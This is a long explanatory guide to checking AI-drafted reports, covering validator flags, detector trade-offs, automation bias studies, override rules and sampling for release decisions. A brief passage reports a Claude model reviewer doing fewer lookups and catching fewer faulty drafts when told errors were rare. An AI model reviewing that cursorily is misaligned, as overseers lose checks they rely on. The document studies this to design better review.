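If the rule selects more flags than the reviewers have time for, they should start with those where a review saves the most money for the time it takes. These are not always the riskiest flags. Suppose two passages each have a 50% chance of containing a £10,000 error. One states B's price, which the reviewer can check against B's offer, so she will certainly catch an error. The other repeats a rumour about B's finances, and she has a 10% chance of finding out whether it is true. Reviewing the price saves £5,000 on average, compared with £500 for the rumour.

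*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues for ranking outputs by the chance of an error, whether a review can help, the impact and the cost. When reviewers could check 20% of the outputs in its test, this ranking did about as well as one based only on risk on one measure of exposure to wrong answers, and better on a different measure. That advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can fix, so a team would need to test those assumptions on its own documents.

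### Choosing between a cautious detector and a precise one

The same reasoning can help a team choose a validator. Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HalluPeer*, studied hallucinations in peer reviews, the reports that researchers write on each other's papers before a conference accepts them. Two experts compared 1,161 reviews from a 2024 conference with the papers under review and found 20 hallucinations. People had written these reviews, so the errors may differ from those in AI-generated text. The researchers then ran several detectors on the same reviews:

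| Detector | Hallucinations caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 20 | 0 | 252 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 0 | 376 | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B, without that training | 19 | 1 | 337 | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 3 | 85% |

Two of the detectors drop out whatever an error costs. GPT-OSS-120B and the untrained Qwen3-32B raised more false alarms than the trained Qwen3-32B without catching anything extra. That leaves a choice between the trained Qwen3-32B and Claude Opus 4.7. Qwen caught three more hallucinations and raised 249 more false alarms:

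249 extra false alarms ÷ 3 extra hallucinations = 83 false alarms per hallucination

Qwen is therefore worth using if a missed hallucination costs more than about 83 needless checks. At £20 per check, the break-even loss is £1,680 per hallucination, including the checks that find the three extra errors. If reviewers recognised only half of the real errors among the flags, that figure would double.

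A team that already uses Claude should consider only what Qwen adds, which is about 250 further flags with three real errors among them. Qwen's overall precision is 7%, or about one real error in 14 flags, which gives a much lower break-even of £272 per hallucination. But that figure counts 17 errors that Claude also found with far fewer checks.

The break-even figure of 83 needless checks is uncertain because Qwen caught only three more hallucinations than Claude. If the difference had been one, the break-even would have been 249. The experts may also have missed some hallucinations, in which case both detectors' recall is lower than it looks.

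The severity of the three errors Claude missed also matters, but the results don't include it. In a separate check of flagged reviews, Lin and colleagues confirmed 11 hallucinations that differ greatly in importance. One review called a method "intent-coupled" instead of "intent-assisted", which would hardly affect the paper's chances of acceptance. Another misquoted a paper and then accused it of contradicting itself, which could count against the paper. If the three missed errors were like the misnamed method, Claude would clearly be the better choice, but if they were false accusations, a conference might well accept 249 extra checks to catch them.

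### Screening in two stages

A team can use both. Lin and colleagues suggest using the trained Qwen3-32B to narrow the 1,161 reviews to 272, then having a person or a stronger model check those.

*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) analyses the costs of such an arrangement in workflows where several AI systems work together. A cheap screen examines every draft and forwards the suspicious ones to a more expensive reviewer. If a share π of drafts contain errors, and the screen forwards a share *r* of the faulty drafts and a share *f* of the sound ones, then:

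share of drafts forwarded = π × *r* + (1 − π) × *f*

share of drafts released with an error = π × (1 − *r*)

For Qwen3-32B on the peer reviews, π is 1.7%, *r* is 100% and *f* is 22.1%, so it would forward 23.4% of them. The arrangement saves money if screening a review costs less than 76.6% of a full check. Its main weakness, shown in the second line, is that the second stage cannot catch an error the screen misses. The screen therefore needs high recall, and its low precision matters less because the second stage can remove false alarms.

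#### Sorting the flags in MAM-AI

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) reports a two-stage evaluation of a medical assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. Ren gave the assistant and two other models the correct guideline passages for 2,989 questions, and tried each model with three sets of instructions. Lynx-70B, a model built to detect hallucinations, then passed or failed every answer.

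Ren reports that Lynx had a precision of 0.36 to 0.57, depending on the model and instructions. It often failed answers that were merely incomplete or that declined to help. A second model, GPT-5, therefore reread each failed answer and sorted it by its main fault. These are the results for the version of the assistant that Ren chose to deploy:

| Main fault according to GPT-5 | Answers | Counted as a hallucination? |
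|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the guideline | 44 | Yes |
| Adds an unsupported claim | 55 | Yes |
| Leaves something out | 26 | No |
| Declines to answer | 7 | No |

By these counts, 99 of the 132 sorted flags were right, a precision of 0.75. Across all nine combinations of model and instructions, precision calculated from the counts ranges from 0.47 to 0.93, higher than the range Ren states. The two ranges may come from different samples. By either range, the second stage removed many flags that did not concern hallucinations.

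The second stage sorted the flags by kind, not severity, so a contradicted dose and a contradicted statistic about how common a disease is would both count as contradictions. Ren was measuring faithfulness to the guidelines, so excluding omissions made sense. A clinical gate that copied the procedure would discard all 26 omission flags, including any for a missing warning about a dangerous drug. For a gate, GPT-5 would also need to classify each fault by its consequence for the patient.

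Lynx's misses are hard to estimate. For each combination, Ren had GPT-5 check 50 answers that Lynx had passed and extrapolated from these samples. The estimated hallucination rate rose from 3.3% to 23.1% for the deployed version, and from 1% to 96% for one combination. Ren considers the higher figures unreliable because GPT-5 penalised long answers for adding sound medical information that was not in the three passages provided. That explanation is plausible, but it casts doubt on GPT-5's sorting of the flags, which used the same strict comparison, and no clinician checked either stage.

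#### Checking the most serious grade again

Ren also used a second model to recheck severity. In a separate test with 312 questions based on cases from Kenya, an LLM judge rated each answer as safe, a minor concern, potentially harmful or dangerous. It rated 31 answers from the two models small enough for the device as dangerous. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared these with reference answers and clinical sources, and found that about four were false alarms and most of the rest were serious errors, such as a penicillin dose about ten times too low. In one false alarm, the answer had recommended standard first aid for a choking child.

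This recheck could lower a grade but not raise one, because Claude did not see the answers that the judge had rated as only potentially harmful, about 49 of them for the deployed version alone. Rechecking the next grade down would matter more if a gate blocked only dangerous answers, since the gate would let through any dangerous answer that the judge had graded too leniently. Ren notes that these assessments come from models and still need clinicians' review.

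### Errors that stop a build and warnings that do not

Software teams have long had to decide which failed checks should stop work. Static analysis tools inspect source code for likely faults without running it. Some do this during the build, when a compiler turns the code into a working program. An error stops the build, but a warning lets it continue.

Google repeatedly found that its developers ignored compiler warnings, so it stopped showing them for its main programming languages. A check now either breaks the build or stays out of the compiler's output. Findings from the second kind of check may appear as comments when a colleague reviews the code. Developers already expect criticism then, and the colleague can press them to respond.

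According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, a check may break the build only if it concerns correctness rather than style, never stops correct code, and reports a problem that developers can easily understand and fix. A check that only comments during code review may be unhelpful up to 10% of the time. Some serious faults appear only as comments because no tool can detect them reliably enough or fix them automatically. Google's choice between blocking and commenting therefore depends on certainty and ease of repair as well as severity.

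#### Correct flags that nobody acts on

Google counts a flag as an "effective false positive" if the developer takes no useful action, even when the flag is correct. By this standard, a correct flag on B's founding year is an effective false positive if the buyer does nothing about it. In one week in 2009, hundreds of Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from a tool called FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. Many described real faults that were not important enough to repair.

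Blocking reports for minor errors would be expensive. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 reports an organisation produces each year have a minor error. If each block costs £20 in staff time and each error would have cost £5, blocking would cost £6,000 a year to prevent £1,500 of losses. It would also give staff a reason to look for ways to bypass the check, which could let critical errors through too.

Google corrects trivial faults automatically where possible, for instance with programs that reformat code. A program could likewise copy B's founding year from the company register. This is safer than asking a language model to rewrite the sentence, because the program changes only the year.

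The company also stopped letting individual developers hide results that annoyed them. Developers had been hiding bad results instead of reporting them, and their complaints after the change revealed faults in the tools, including a checker that was running on code in the wrong programming language. An organisation that lets each reviewer switch off a noisy validator could miss similar faults.

#### A conflict with the cost rule

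If the ratio of "Not useful" clicks to requests for a fix exceeds 10% for a review-time tool, Google disables the tool until its owners improve it. The cost rule can allow far more false alarms. For a £10,000 error, it calls for review even if 499 of every 500 flags are wrong.

The two conflict because the rule treats the reviewer's chance of catching an error as fixed. Someone who has dismissed hundreds of false alarms is unlikely to study the next flag as carefully as the first. If that person's chance of catching an error fell from 100% to 10%, the threshold would rise from 0.2% to 2%, or one real error in 50 flags. Teams should measure how many errors reviewers catch at the rate of false alarms they will face in practice.

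Google's 10% limit doesn't suit every setting either. Google's developers can ignore a comment, and most faults they miss are easy to fix later. A pharmacist whose job is to check flagged doses can reasonably work with many more false alarms, especially if each takes only a few seconds to dismiss.

### Setting the gate for the procurement report

The table applies the cost rule to the six errors. The probabilities and losses are illustrative, except for the £500,000 extra cost of choosing B over A. A review costs £20, and the reviewer catches 80% of errors.

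| Flag | Chance that it is right | Loss if uncorrected | Average saving from review | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's price | 90% | £500,000 | £360,000 | Hold |
| Termination penalty | 100% | £50,000 | £40,000 | Block |
| "No outages in 2025" | 40% | £5,000 | £1,600 | Hold |
| Regulation | 50% | £2,000 | £800 | Hold |
| Cited study | 50% | £10 | £4 | Annotate |
| B's founding year | 90% | £5 | £3.60 | Pass, or copy the year from the register |

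The gate blocks a draft with an empty penalty field, which is a major error, but only holds a draft with a price mismatch for review, even though that error is critical. The empty field needs no human judgment, since the draft can go back until somebody fills it in. The price mismatch might be a false alarm caused by rounding or tax, so a person should compare the draft with the offer.

The £20 includes the time to open the report and find the suppliers' offers. Once the reviewer has done that to check the price, checking the founding year might cost only another £2, which is less than the £3.60 it saves. The gate should show her the small flags too, listed below the ones that caused the hold.

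## Human review after the automated checks

When a gate holds a draft, a reviewer has to decide what happens next. She may know things that no validator can look up, for instance that supplier B lost its main data centre last week. But she may also approve a wrong price because the draft looks finished and she has twenty more to read. The review process has to use her knowledge without relying on her to catch every error.

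### What reviewers catch

Human review can remove many errors. *For the record*, a literature review on software that turns spoken consultations into notes, cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. According to the paper, omissions may be especially hard to spot.

Clinicians also seem to prefer drafts with fewer errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) ran an automated error finder over 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients. The 132 drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 in the drafts they discarded. But a few subtle errors were more common in the used drafts, including failures to refer a patient for more urgent care. That difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two messages out of 132, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier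 finding that doctors reviewing such messages caught only a quarter to a third of the errors.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system reports and discount evidence against it. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a reviewer can show this bias by following wrong advice or by missing a problem that the system did not flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

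Results look much more reassuring in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), which reports a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology. Pathologists corrected a wrong diagnosis in 9.1% of 5,264 assisted readings and lost accuracy in 0.6%.

These results are compatible because the percentages have different denominators. When an AI system is rarely wrong, people have few chances to follow it into an error, so harm will be rare across all cases even if people usually follow its mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, reported enough detail to calculate both percentages. Their 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI answer and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and physicians switched from a right answer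 to a wrong one in 23 of 736 decisions (3%). But in the 48 decisions where the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, 17 answers (35%) changed from right to wrong. The 35% is the better guide to what will happen when a draft contains a critical error.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found that studies disagree about whether experts show automation bias at all, and that too few of them test the people who would use the system. An organisation should therefore be wary of relying on a rate of automation bias from someone else's study.

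### Checking emissions figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 2,784 online workers on a task close to document review. The workers saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and judged whether each figure was correct. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

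The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong, depending on the group. The researchers scored the other seven, of which four were wrong. How often workers rejected a wrong figure depended on the kind of error:

| What was wrong with the figure | Workers who rejected it |
|---|---|
| A misspelling or confused digits | 82% |
| The figure belonged to another year or another class of emissions | About 77% |
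| The figure broke the task's rules on what to count | 31% |

The workers had the rules on screen, but applying them took some understanding of emissions accounting. People without that understanding also rejected correct content. Only 21% accepted the correct figure suggested for BlackBerry, because recognising it as correct required knowing two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Each rate is based on very few tables, so another set of reports could give quite different rates.

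Overall accuracy was between 66% and 68%, only 9 to 11 percentage points above the 57% a worker would have scored by rejecting all seven suggestions.

#### The effort of making a correction

Half of the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions and so let more wrong figures through, which Beck and colleagues present as a cognitive shortcut that harms the work. But these workers also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher than that of the other workers (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for other factors.

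This is still a bad trade for a gate meant to stop critical errors. Accepting B's wrong price could cost the company £500,000, while wrongly rejecting a correct price wastes only a few minutes. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. A team with only one reviewer could instead ask her to copy the figure from the source whether she accepts or rejects the draft, so that accepting is no longer easier. The experiment tested neither arrangement.

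#### Who reviews, and for what reward

Attitude to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered a survey on the subject at least a week earlier, sceptics were more accurate because they missed fewer errors. But they also rejected more correct figures, and the experiment favoured them because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. If only one figure in fifty were wrong, their false alarms would matter much more.

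A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of workers had no consistent effect. The bonus may have been too small, or the chance of winning it too low, to matter. Whether workers first saw three right or three wrong suggestions made no real difference either. That is surprising, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes from other research that early experience with a system strongly shapes how people use it later.

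The workers earned £1.95 for the task and had no responsibility for the result. A finance officer who signs off emissions figures has more knowledge and more to lose, but also more drafts to read and a deadline. The experiment can't show which of these differences would matter most. It also had no group that worked without suggestions, so the workers may have missed some errors because the tables were difficult, not because the supposed AI influenced them.

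### Hiding doubtful content from the reader

One way to keep people from following wrong advice is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition's three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease, each with its own treatment. A patient can have several of these causes at once or none.

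Every clinician treated three simulated patients, based on real ones, without AI. They then treated six more with a model that scored the likelihood of each cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly chose 125 clinicians to see all the scores. For the other 134, they replaced the scores most likely to mislead with a message that the model "defers to you". These are the results for the conditions whose scores were candidates for hiding:

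| | No AI | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatments given when the patient did not need them (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatments withheld when the patient needed them (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the scores removed nearly all of the increase in unnecessary treatment but none of the increase in undertreatment. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake in these patients. Before starting, the clinicians had confirmed that a deferral was not a prediction that the patient was healthy. Even so, some may have taken a missing score to mean that the condition was absent, or given more thought to the conditions that still had scores.

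The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide, and about nine in ten of the hidden scores were wrong. A real system would have to rely on its own uncertainty, so it would hide more good advice and show some confident mistakes. Also, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the decline. In an exploratory comparison, undertreatment rose from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. Training might therefore help, although the experienced users were also older and more often physicians.

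A gate that silently deletes a doubtful claim could cause the same problem in a document. If it removed an unconfirmed termination penalty from the procurement report, the head of procurement might conclude that B charged none. The deletion would replace a possible hallucination with an omission. It is safer to leave a line such as "Termination penalty not confirmed: see clause 14 of B's offer", so that she knows where to check.

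### Does a "passed" label make reviewers less careful?

The physicians in the dermatology study provide some of the closest evidence. Before deciding whether to change their answers, they judged whether the AI's cited sources supported its answer. When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, perceived support made a large difference:

| Physician's view of the citations | Kept the right answer |
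|---|---|
| None supported the AI's answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

A "passed" label would have a similar role, since it would look like outside evidence that the draft's content is sound. But the support was not assigned at random. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have read the citations more generously, and some wrong answers may have been more plausible than others. Citations also had a clear benefit. When the AI was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted the right answer 77% of the time if they saw support for it and 34% if they did not.

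*Verified, not generated* (2026) warns that a "verified" label can keep reassuring people after the checking has become cursory, for example because the volume of material has grown or a new model has changed the kinds of errors. The university students in the study used AI-written study materials that a tutor had checked, and their accounts suggest that they treated the label as a substitute for checking.

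LLM reviewers can become careless too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked drafts against companies' financial statements, looking up one line at a time. When the researchers told it that 3% of drafts were faulty, although the true rate was 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups. In a separate test, the model caught 32% of faulty drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The researchers note that this shows nothing directly about people. The results are still a good reason not to tell a second-stage LLM judge that a draft has already passed.

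A sensible precaution is to show human reviewers a description of what the validator did instead of "passed", such as "Price matches page 4 of B's offer. No check examined the delivery dates." A team could test the effect by planting errors in some drafts, showing the label on a random half of them, and comparing how many errors the reviewers find in each half.

### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

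Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* found that asking people to decide before they see an AI recommendation reduces over-reliance on it. But the dermatology physicians had all recorded their own answers first, and many still abandoned correct ones. The order may matter less for overall accuracy. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

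Deciding first is still worthwhile for the few facts on which a decision depends, because it takes little time. For the procurement report, the review could go as follows:

1. The reviewer reads who will use the report, for what decision, and which fields are critical.
2. Before opening the draft, she takes the critical facts from the sources. She finds B's price in B's offer and enters £2.1m.
3. A program compares her entries with the draft and lists any differences.
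4. She reads the draft without seeing the validators' flags, and uses the list of required content to look for omissions.
5. She opens the flags, starting with the most severe. Each shows the doubtful claim beside the source passage.
6. She marks each flag as a real error, a false alarm or undecided. A colleague makes the corrections, and the validators run again.

Reading the draft before the flags guards against the risk that a reviewer may skim whatever the checks did not flag. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study of a similar problem, in which incorrect prompts from cancer-detection software made readers miss cancers that they had found without the software.

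A flag should show the reviewer the source passage, which matters more than an LLM judge's explanation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong recommendations. The flag should also name the exact figure in doubt rather than give a general warning that the AI system may make mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) finds weak and mixed evidence that such general warnings work.

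The "undecided" option means a reviewer doesn't have to guess. Without it, she has to call a flag a false alarm or a real error even when she doesn't know which it is, and under time pressure she will probably choose whichever lets the report go out.

Running all six steps on every document would take too long. A team could run all six on reports with critical fields and start at the fifth step for the rest, if the expected loss is small enough under the rule for sending flags to review.

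### Which errors need a specialist

The emissions experiment suggests that reviewers don't need special training for questions they can settle by comparing two passages, but that questions that depend on a rule or fact found in neither passage should go to someone who knows it.

An assistant can compare B's price with the offer, or its founding year with the company register. If the two prices differ because one includes tax and optional services, a buyer should decide which figure is comparable with A's. If the database lookup could not find a regulation, a lawyer should check whether it has a different name or does not exist. In a clinical note, a clerk can check that the dose matches the prescription, but a pharmacist has to judge whether the prescribed dose makes sense for the patient.

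The specialist should get the question and the sources before she sees the first reviewer's answer, because even experts can be swayed by suggestion, as the very experienced radiologists were. Her time is scarce, so sending her every flag would probably make her reviews more hurried.

### Who may lift a block

There is a strong case for letting a person overrule any check. In the audit of cardiology answers, 39% of the verifier's flags were wrong. Even an accurate rule can fail in an unusual case. Suppose a hospital blocks any discharge letter with a morphine dose above a fixed limit. A patient with advanced cancer may have safely taken more than that for months, and her letter has to give the real dose. If nobody can lift the block, staff may enter a lower dose to get the letter through, or send the details by another route that has no checks.

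The argument against this is that the person lifting the block may be the one most likely to be wrong. The author of a report wants it finished, and repeated false alarms may have made a reviewer careless. In the *Flycatcher* trademark case, a lawyer was able to file a brief citing 14 nonexistent cases on his own authority. Requiring a second person to find the text of each judgment before filing would probably have stopped him.

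Requiring two people to agree has costs as well as benefits. Suppose each of two reviewers would wrongly lift 20% of justified blocks and correctly lift 90% of mistaken ones. If they decide independently:

justified blocks that both wrongly lift = 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%

mistaken blocks that both correctly lift = 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%

The second reviewer cuts wrongful releases from 20% to 4% but raises the share of sound documents that stay blocked from 10% to 19%. That tradeoff is worthwhile for critical errors such as a fatal dose, but not for minor ones such as a wrong founding year. Most of the benefit disappears if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and goes along with it.

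People should therefore be able to overrule every check that can be wrong, but no one should lift a block on a possible critical error alone. The following rules would put this into practice:

- The reviewer may dismiss a flag on a minor or major error alone if she gives a reason.
- Lifting a block on a possible critical error takes a second person, who knows the subject, did not write the draft and does not have to meet its deadline.
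- Nobody may override an empty required field, because staff can always fill it in truthfully, if necessary with "not known".
- If waiting could do more harm than the suspected error, one authorised person may release the document with a visible warning. A second person reviews that decision by the next working day.

Managers should not be able to lift a block just because they are senior. A hospital director knows less about a dose than the pharmacist does, and she may feel more pressure to clear the queue.

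### When the validator and the reviewer disagree

A disagreement has a cause, and finding it is usually quicker than arguing over whether to trust people or programs. The draft should stay on hold in the meantime. These are common causes in a procurement report:

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The validator used the wrong passage | It compared B's price with last year's price list | The reviewer dismisses the flag and cites the right page, and the team corrects the search |
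| The reviewer overlooked something | She read the monthly price as the annual one | A colleague corrects the draft, and the flag stands |
| They relied on different sources | B's offer gives £2.1m, but a later letter gives £1.9m | The reviewer applies the rule on which source takes precedence |
| The answer depends on judgement | One month without an outage may or may not count as a record of reliability | The person who settles disputes decides |

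A second language model may help find the relevant passage, but its verdict should not be final, because models used as judges tend to miss the same errors.

The reviewer may also find an error that every validator missed. The team should correct it and then search other drafts from the same system, including those already sent out, for the same error. If a validator accepted the monthly price as the annual price in one report, it may have done so in others.

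None of this works without a record. *Verified, not generated* recommends recording what somebody checked, who did it and when. For a gate, the record should also include:

- the exact draft, the sources, and the versions of the AI system and validators
- each flag and the passage behind it
- the reviewer's answers from before she saw the draft, and any later changes
- the reason for each dismissed flag or lifted block, with the names of the people who approved it
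- the parts of the document that nobody checked.

Keeping the reviewer's first answers shows when a validator led her to change a correct one. For example, if she entered £2.1m from B's offer and later accepted £1.2m because the number-matching program had found that figure elsewhere in the offer, the record would show both the program's mistake and hers.

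## Release rules and the measurement of errors that get through

After the checks and the human review, somebody has to decide whether to release the document. Reviewers normally correct the errors they find, but some errors have no quick correction, and others may have been missed. The number found helps estimate how many remain. If reviewers catch 80% of errors and have found 42 in a report, it probably contains about ten more. The organisation also has to decide whether to keep using the AI system, which depends on how many serious errors get past all the checks.

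### Three rules for one document

A weighted total adds up penalty points, as MQM does for translations. With 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, the uncorrected procurement report scores 42:

(1 × 25) + (3 × 5) + (2 × 1) = 42

A report with 42 minor errors has the same score. In that report, 42 of 200 claims are wrong or misleading, compared with five of 200 in the procurement report, whose sixth error is an omission. Yet a reader would choose the wrong supplier based on the procurement report and the right one based on the other.

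An organisation can set a separate limit for each grade instead of adding the grades together. It can also have a veto, refusing to release any document with a critical error. The table applies the three rules to five reports, using illustrative limits.

| Errors in the report | Score | Total of at most 30 | At most 0 critical, 2 major and 20 minor | Veto only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 critical, 3 major, 2 minor | 42 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
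| 42 minor | 42 | Reject | Reject | Release |
| 1 critical | 25 | Release | Reject | Reject |
| 2 major, 15 minor | 25 | Release | Release | Release |
| 3 major | 15 | Release | Reject | Release |

The weighted total gives the worst result in the third row, where a report that recommends the wrong supplier is released because the rest of it is clean. Raising the critical weight above 30 would prevent this, but any single critical error would then block release, as it would under a veto rule.

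Weighted totals cause more trouble when the penalty limit rises with the length of the text. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, suggest that a buyer of legal translation might accept 5 penalty points per 1,000 words, and a buyer of informal technical help 28. A critical error adds 25 points, so a legal text of 5,000 words or a technical text of 900 words could contain one and still pass if it had no other errors. They note that many quality systems avoid this by failing any text with a critical error.

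A separate limit on major errors should also rise more slowly than the length of the document. A large translation buyer told Lommel and colleagues that one major mistranslation might be enough to fail a single page, but that it would rather fail a seven-page text at three or four than at seven.

#### For and against a veto

The best argument for a veto is that a critical error, by definition, reverses the decision, and 199 correct claims do not make up for that. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with averages using a hypothetical answer that scores 0.9 on three necessary measures and 0.1 on a fourth. The ordinary average is 0.70, while a rule that takes the lowest value gives 0.1.

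A veto also requires a fairly simple judgment from graders. In *How2Everything* (2026), a study of AI-written instructions, a procedure fails if it has at least one critical failure. Annotators agreed more often on whether a procedure had any such failure than on where the first one occurred.

The main objection is that a veto makes the outcome depend on the boundary between critical and major errors, which may be the least reliable in the scale. When a clinician and two language models graded omitted facts, the clinician agreed with only three of the models' seven critical grades. Suppose a report has five major errors, and a grader has a 10% chance of wrongly calling each one critical. The chance of a mistaken veto is then:

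1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

*A Reference-Free Score* raises the same objection to using the lowest value, since one badly calibrated measure can decide the result. It recommends the geometric mean instead, which multiplies the four values and takes the fourth root. In the example, that gives 0.52, between the other two results. This compromise is useful for a score, but less so for deciding whether to release a report, because that decision has only two outcomes.

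A weighted total also depends on the boundary between major and critical, though less abruptly, since moving one error across it adds 20 points. It is better to keep the veto and have a second person confirm each critical grade before the report goes back to its author. If the second opinion costs £20, the mistaken vetoes in the example would add about £8 to the average cost of such a report, whereas releasing B's wrong price could cost £500,000.

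A grader can also make the opposite mistake and call a critical error major, so the veto never applies. A limit on major errors gives some protection, because a report with several major errors is still held back. A veto combined with limits for the lower grades is therefore safer than a veto alone.

#### Using a score as well

Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, combine all these ideas in a test of AI coding systems. An engineer writes a request for a change to a real program, and a grader checks the AI system's attempt against weighted criteria that add up to 1. The grader also applies two kinds of stricter rule:

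- If the change fails a "blocker", an essential requirement, its score cannot rise above a cap such as 0.60.
- If it fails a "gate", such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, its score is 0.

A change that earned 0.90 on the weighted criteria would therefore drop to 0.60 if it failed a blocker and to 0 if it failed a gate. Partial scores help compare systems. Four of the seven models earned full marks on only 1.0% to 3.8% of attempts, so a pass-or-fail score would hardly have separated them. With partial credit, their averages ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, and one was clearly ahead of the other three.

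*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of how well models follow long conversations, reports two figures for a similar reason. One is the weighted share of requirements that an answer meets. The other is a pass-or-fail result, where an answer passes only if it meets every requirement and a person could use it as it stands. Pass-or-fail results alone would not distinguish an answer that missed one detail from an answer that missed twenty.

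An organisation can do the same with its reports, using the veto and the limits to decide whether to release each report, and the weighted total to track from month to month whether the drafts are improving.

### How many reports to check

A clean sample says less about rare errors than most people expect. Suppose reviewers read 300 randomly chosen reports and find no critical error. If 1% of all reports had one, the chance of a clean sample would be:

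(1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ = 0.049

So a clean sample of 300 would still turn up about one time in 20 if the true rate were 1%. This is what it means to rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes, there is a convenient approximation:

highest rate still plausible = 3 ÷ number of reports checked

Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean reports, and ruling out a rate above 0.01% takes about 30,000. A large organisation that produces 10,000 reports a year would have 100 with critical errors at a rate of 1%, and ten at 0.1%.

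The release rule for a system should use this upper limit rather than the observed rate, which is zero for every clean sample, however small. If the organisation can tolerate critical errors in 1% of reports, 300 clean reports are just enough to approve the system. If reviewers find one critical error among the 300, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and they need to read more reports before approving it.

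The approximation assumes that reviewers catch every critical error in the sample. If they catch only 80%, a clean sample of 300 rules out rates above 3 ÷ (300 × 0.8), or 1.25%. The reports must also come from the same model and instructions, like the items in a lot for acceptance sampling.

Small organisations cannot collect enough reports this way. A company that writes 40 procurement reports a year would need 75 years to reach 3,000. It should instead check the critical fields in every report and measure how well its gates catch errors it has inserted on purpose, since it can create as many of those as it needs.

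#### Sampling the riskiest sections more heavily

Reviewers can learn more from the same amount of reading by concentrating on passages where critical errors are most likely. Lommel and colleagues point out that errors are not spread evenly through a translation, and the same is probably true of procurement reports.

Suppose 1,000 reports contain 10,000 sections, of which 1,000 are about price. Unknown to the reviewers, 2% of the price sections and 0.1% of the others have a critical error, which makes 29 errors in all. The reviewers have time for 1,000 sections:

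| | Price sections read | Other sections read | Critical errors they can expect to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 100 | 900 | 2.9 |
| Heavier sampling of price sections | 500 | 500 | 10.5 |

Heavier sampling finds more than three times as many errors, which gives the team more to learn from, but it also makes the system look worse than it is. If the reviewers find ten errors in the price sections and one elsewhere, the raw rate is 11 in 1,000, or 1.1%.

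To correct the estimate, they divide each error by the chance that its section had of being in the sample. That chance was 500 in 1,000, or 1/2, for a price section and 500 in 9,000, or 1/18, for any other section. Each error in a price section therefore counts as two and each error elsewhere as 18:

estimated total = (10 × 2) + (1 × 18) = 38 errors

estimated rate = 38 ÷ 10,000 = 0.38%

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) uses it to compare language models and shows that it is right on average. A single estimate can still be well off, as it is here, where the true total is 29. The estimate is typically off by about 13 errors with the heavier sampling and 16 with a simple random sample, so the heavier sampling improves accuracy less than it increases the number of errors found. Most of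 the remaining uncertainty comes from the other sections, where finding one more or one fewer error changes the estimate by 18.

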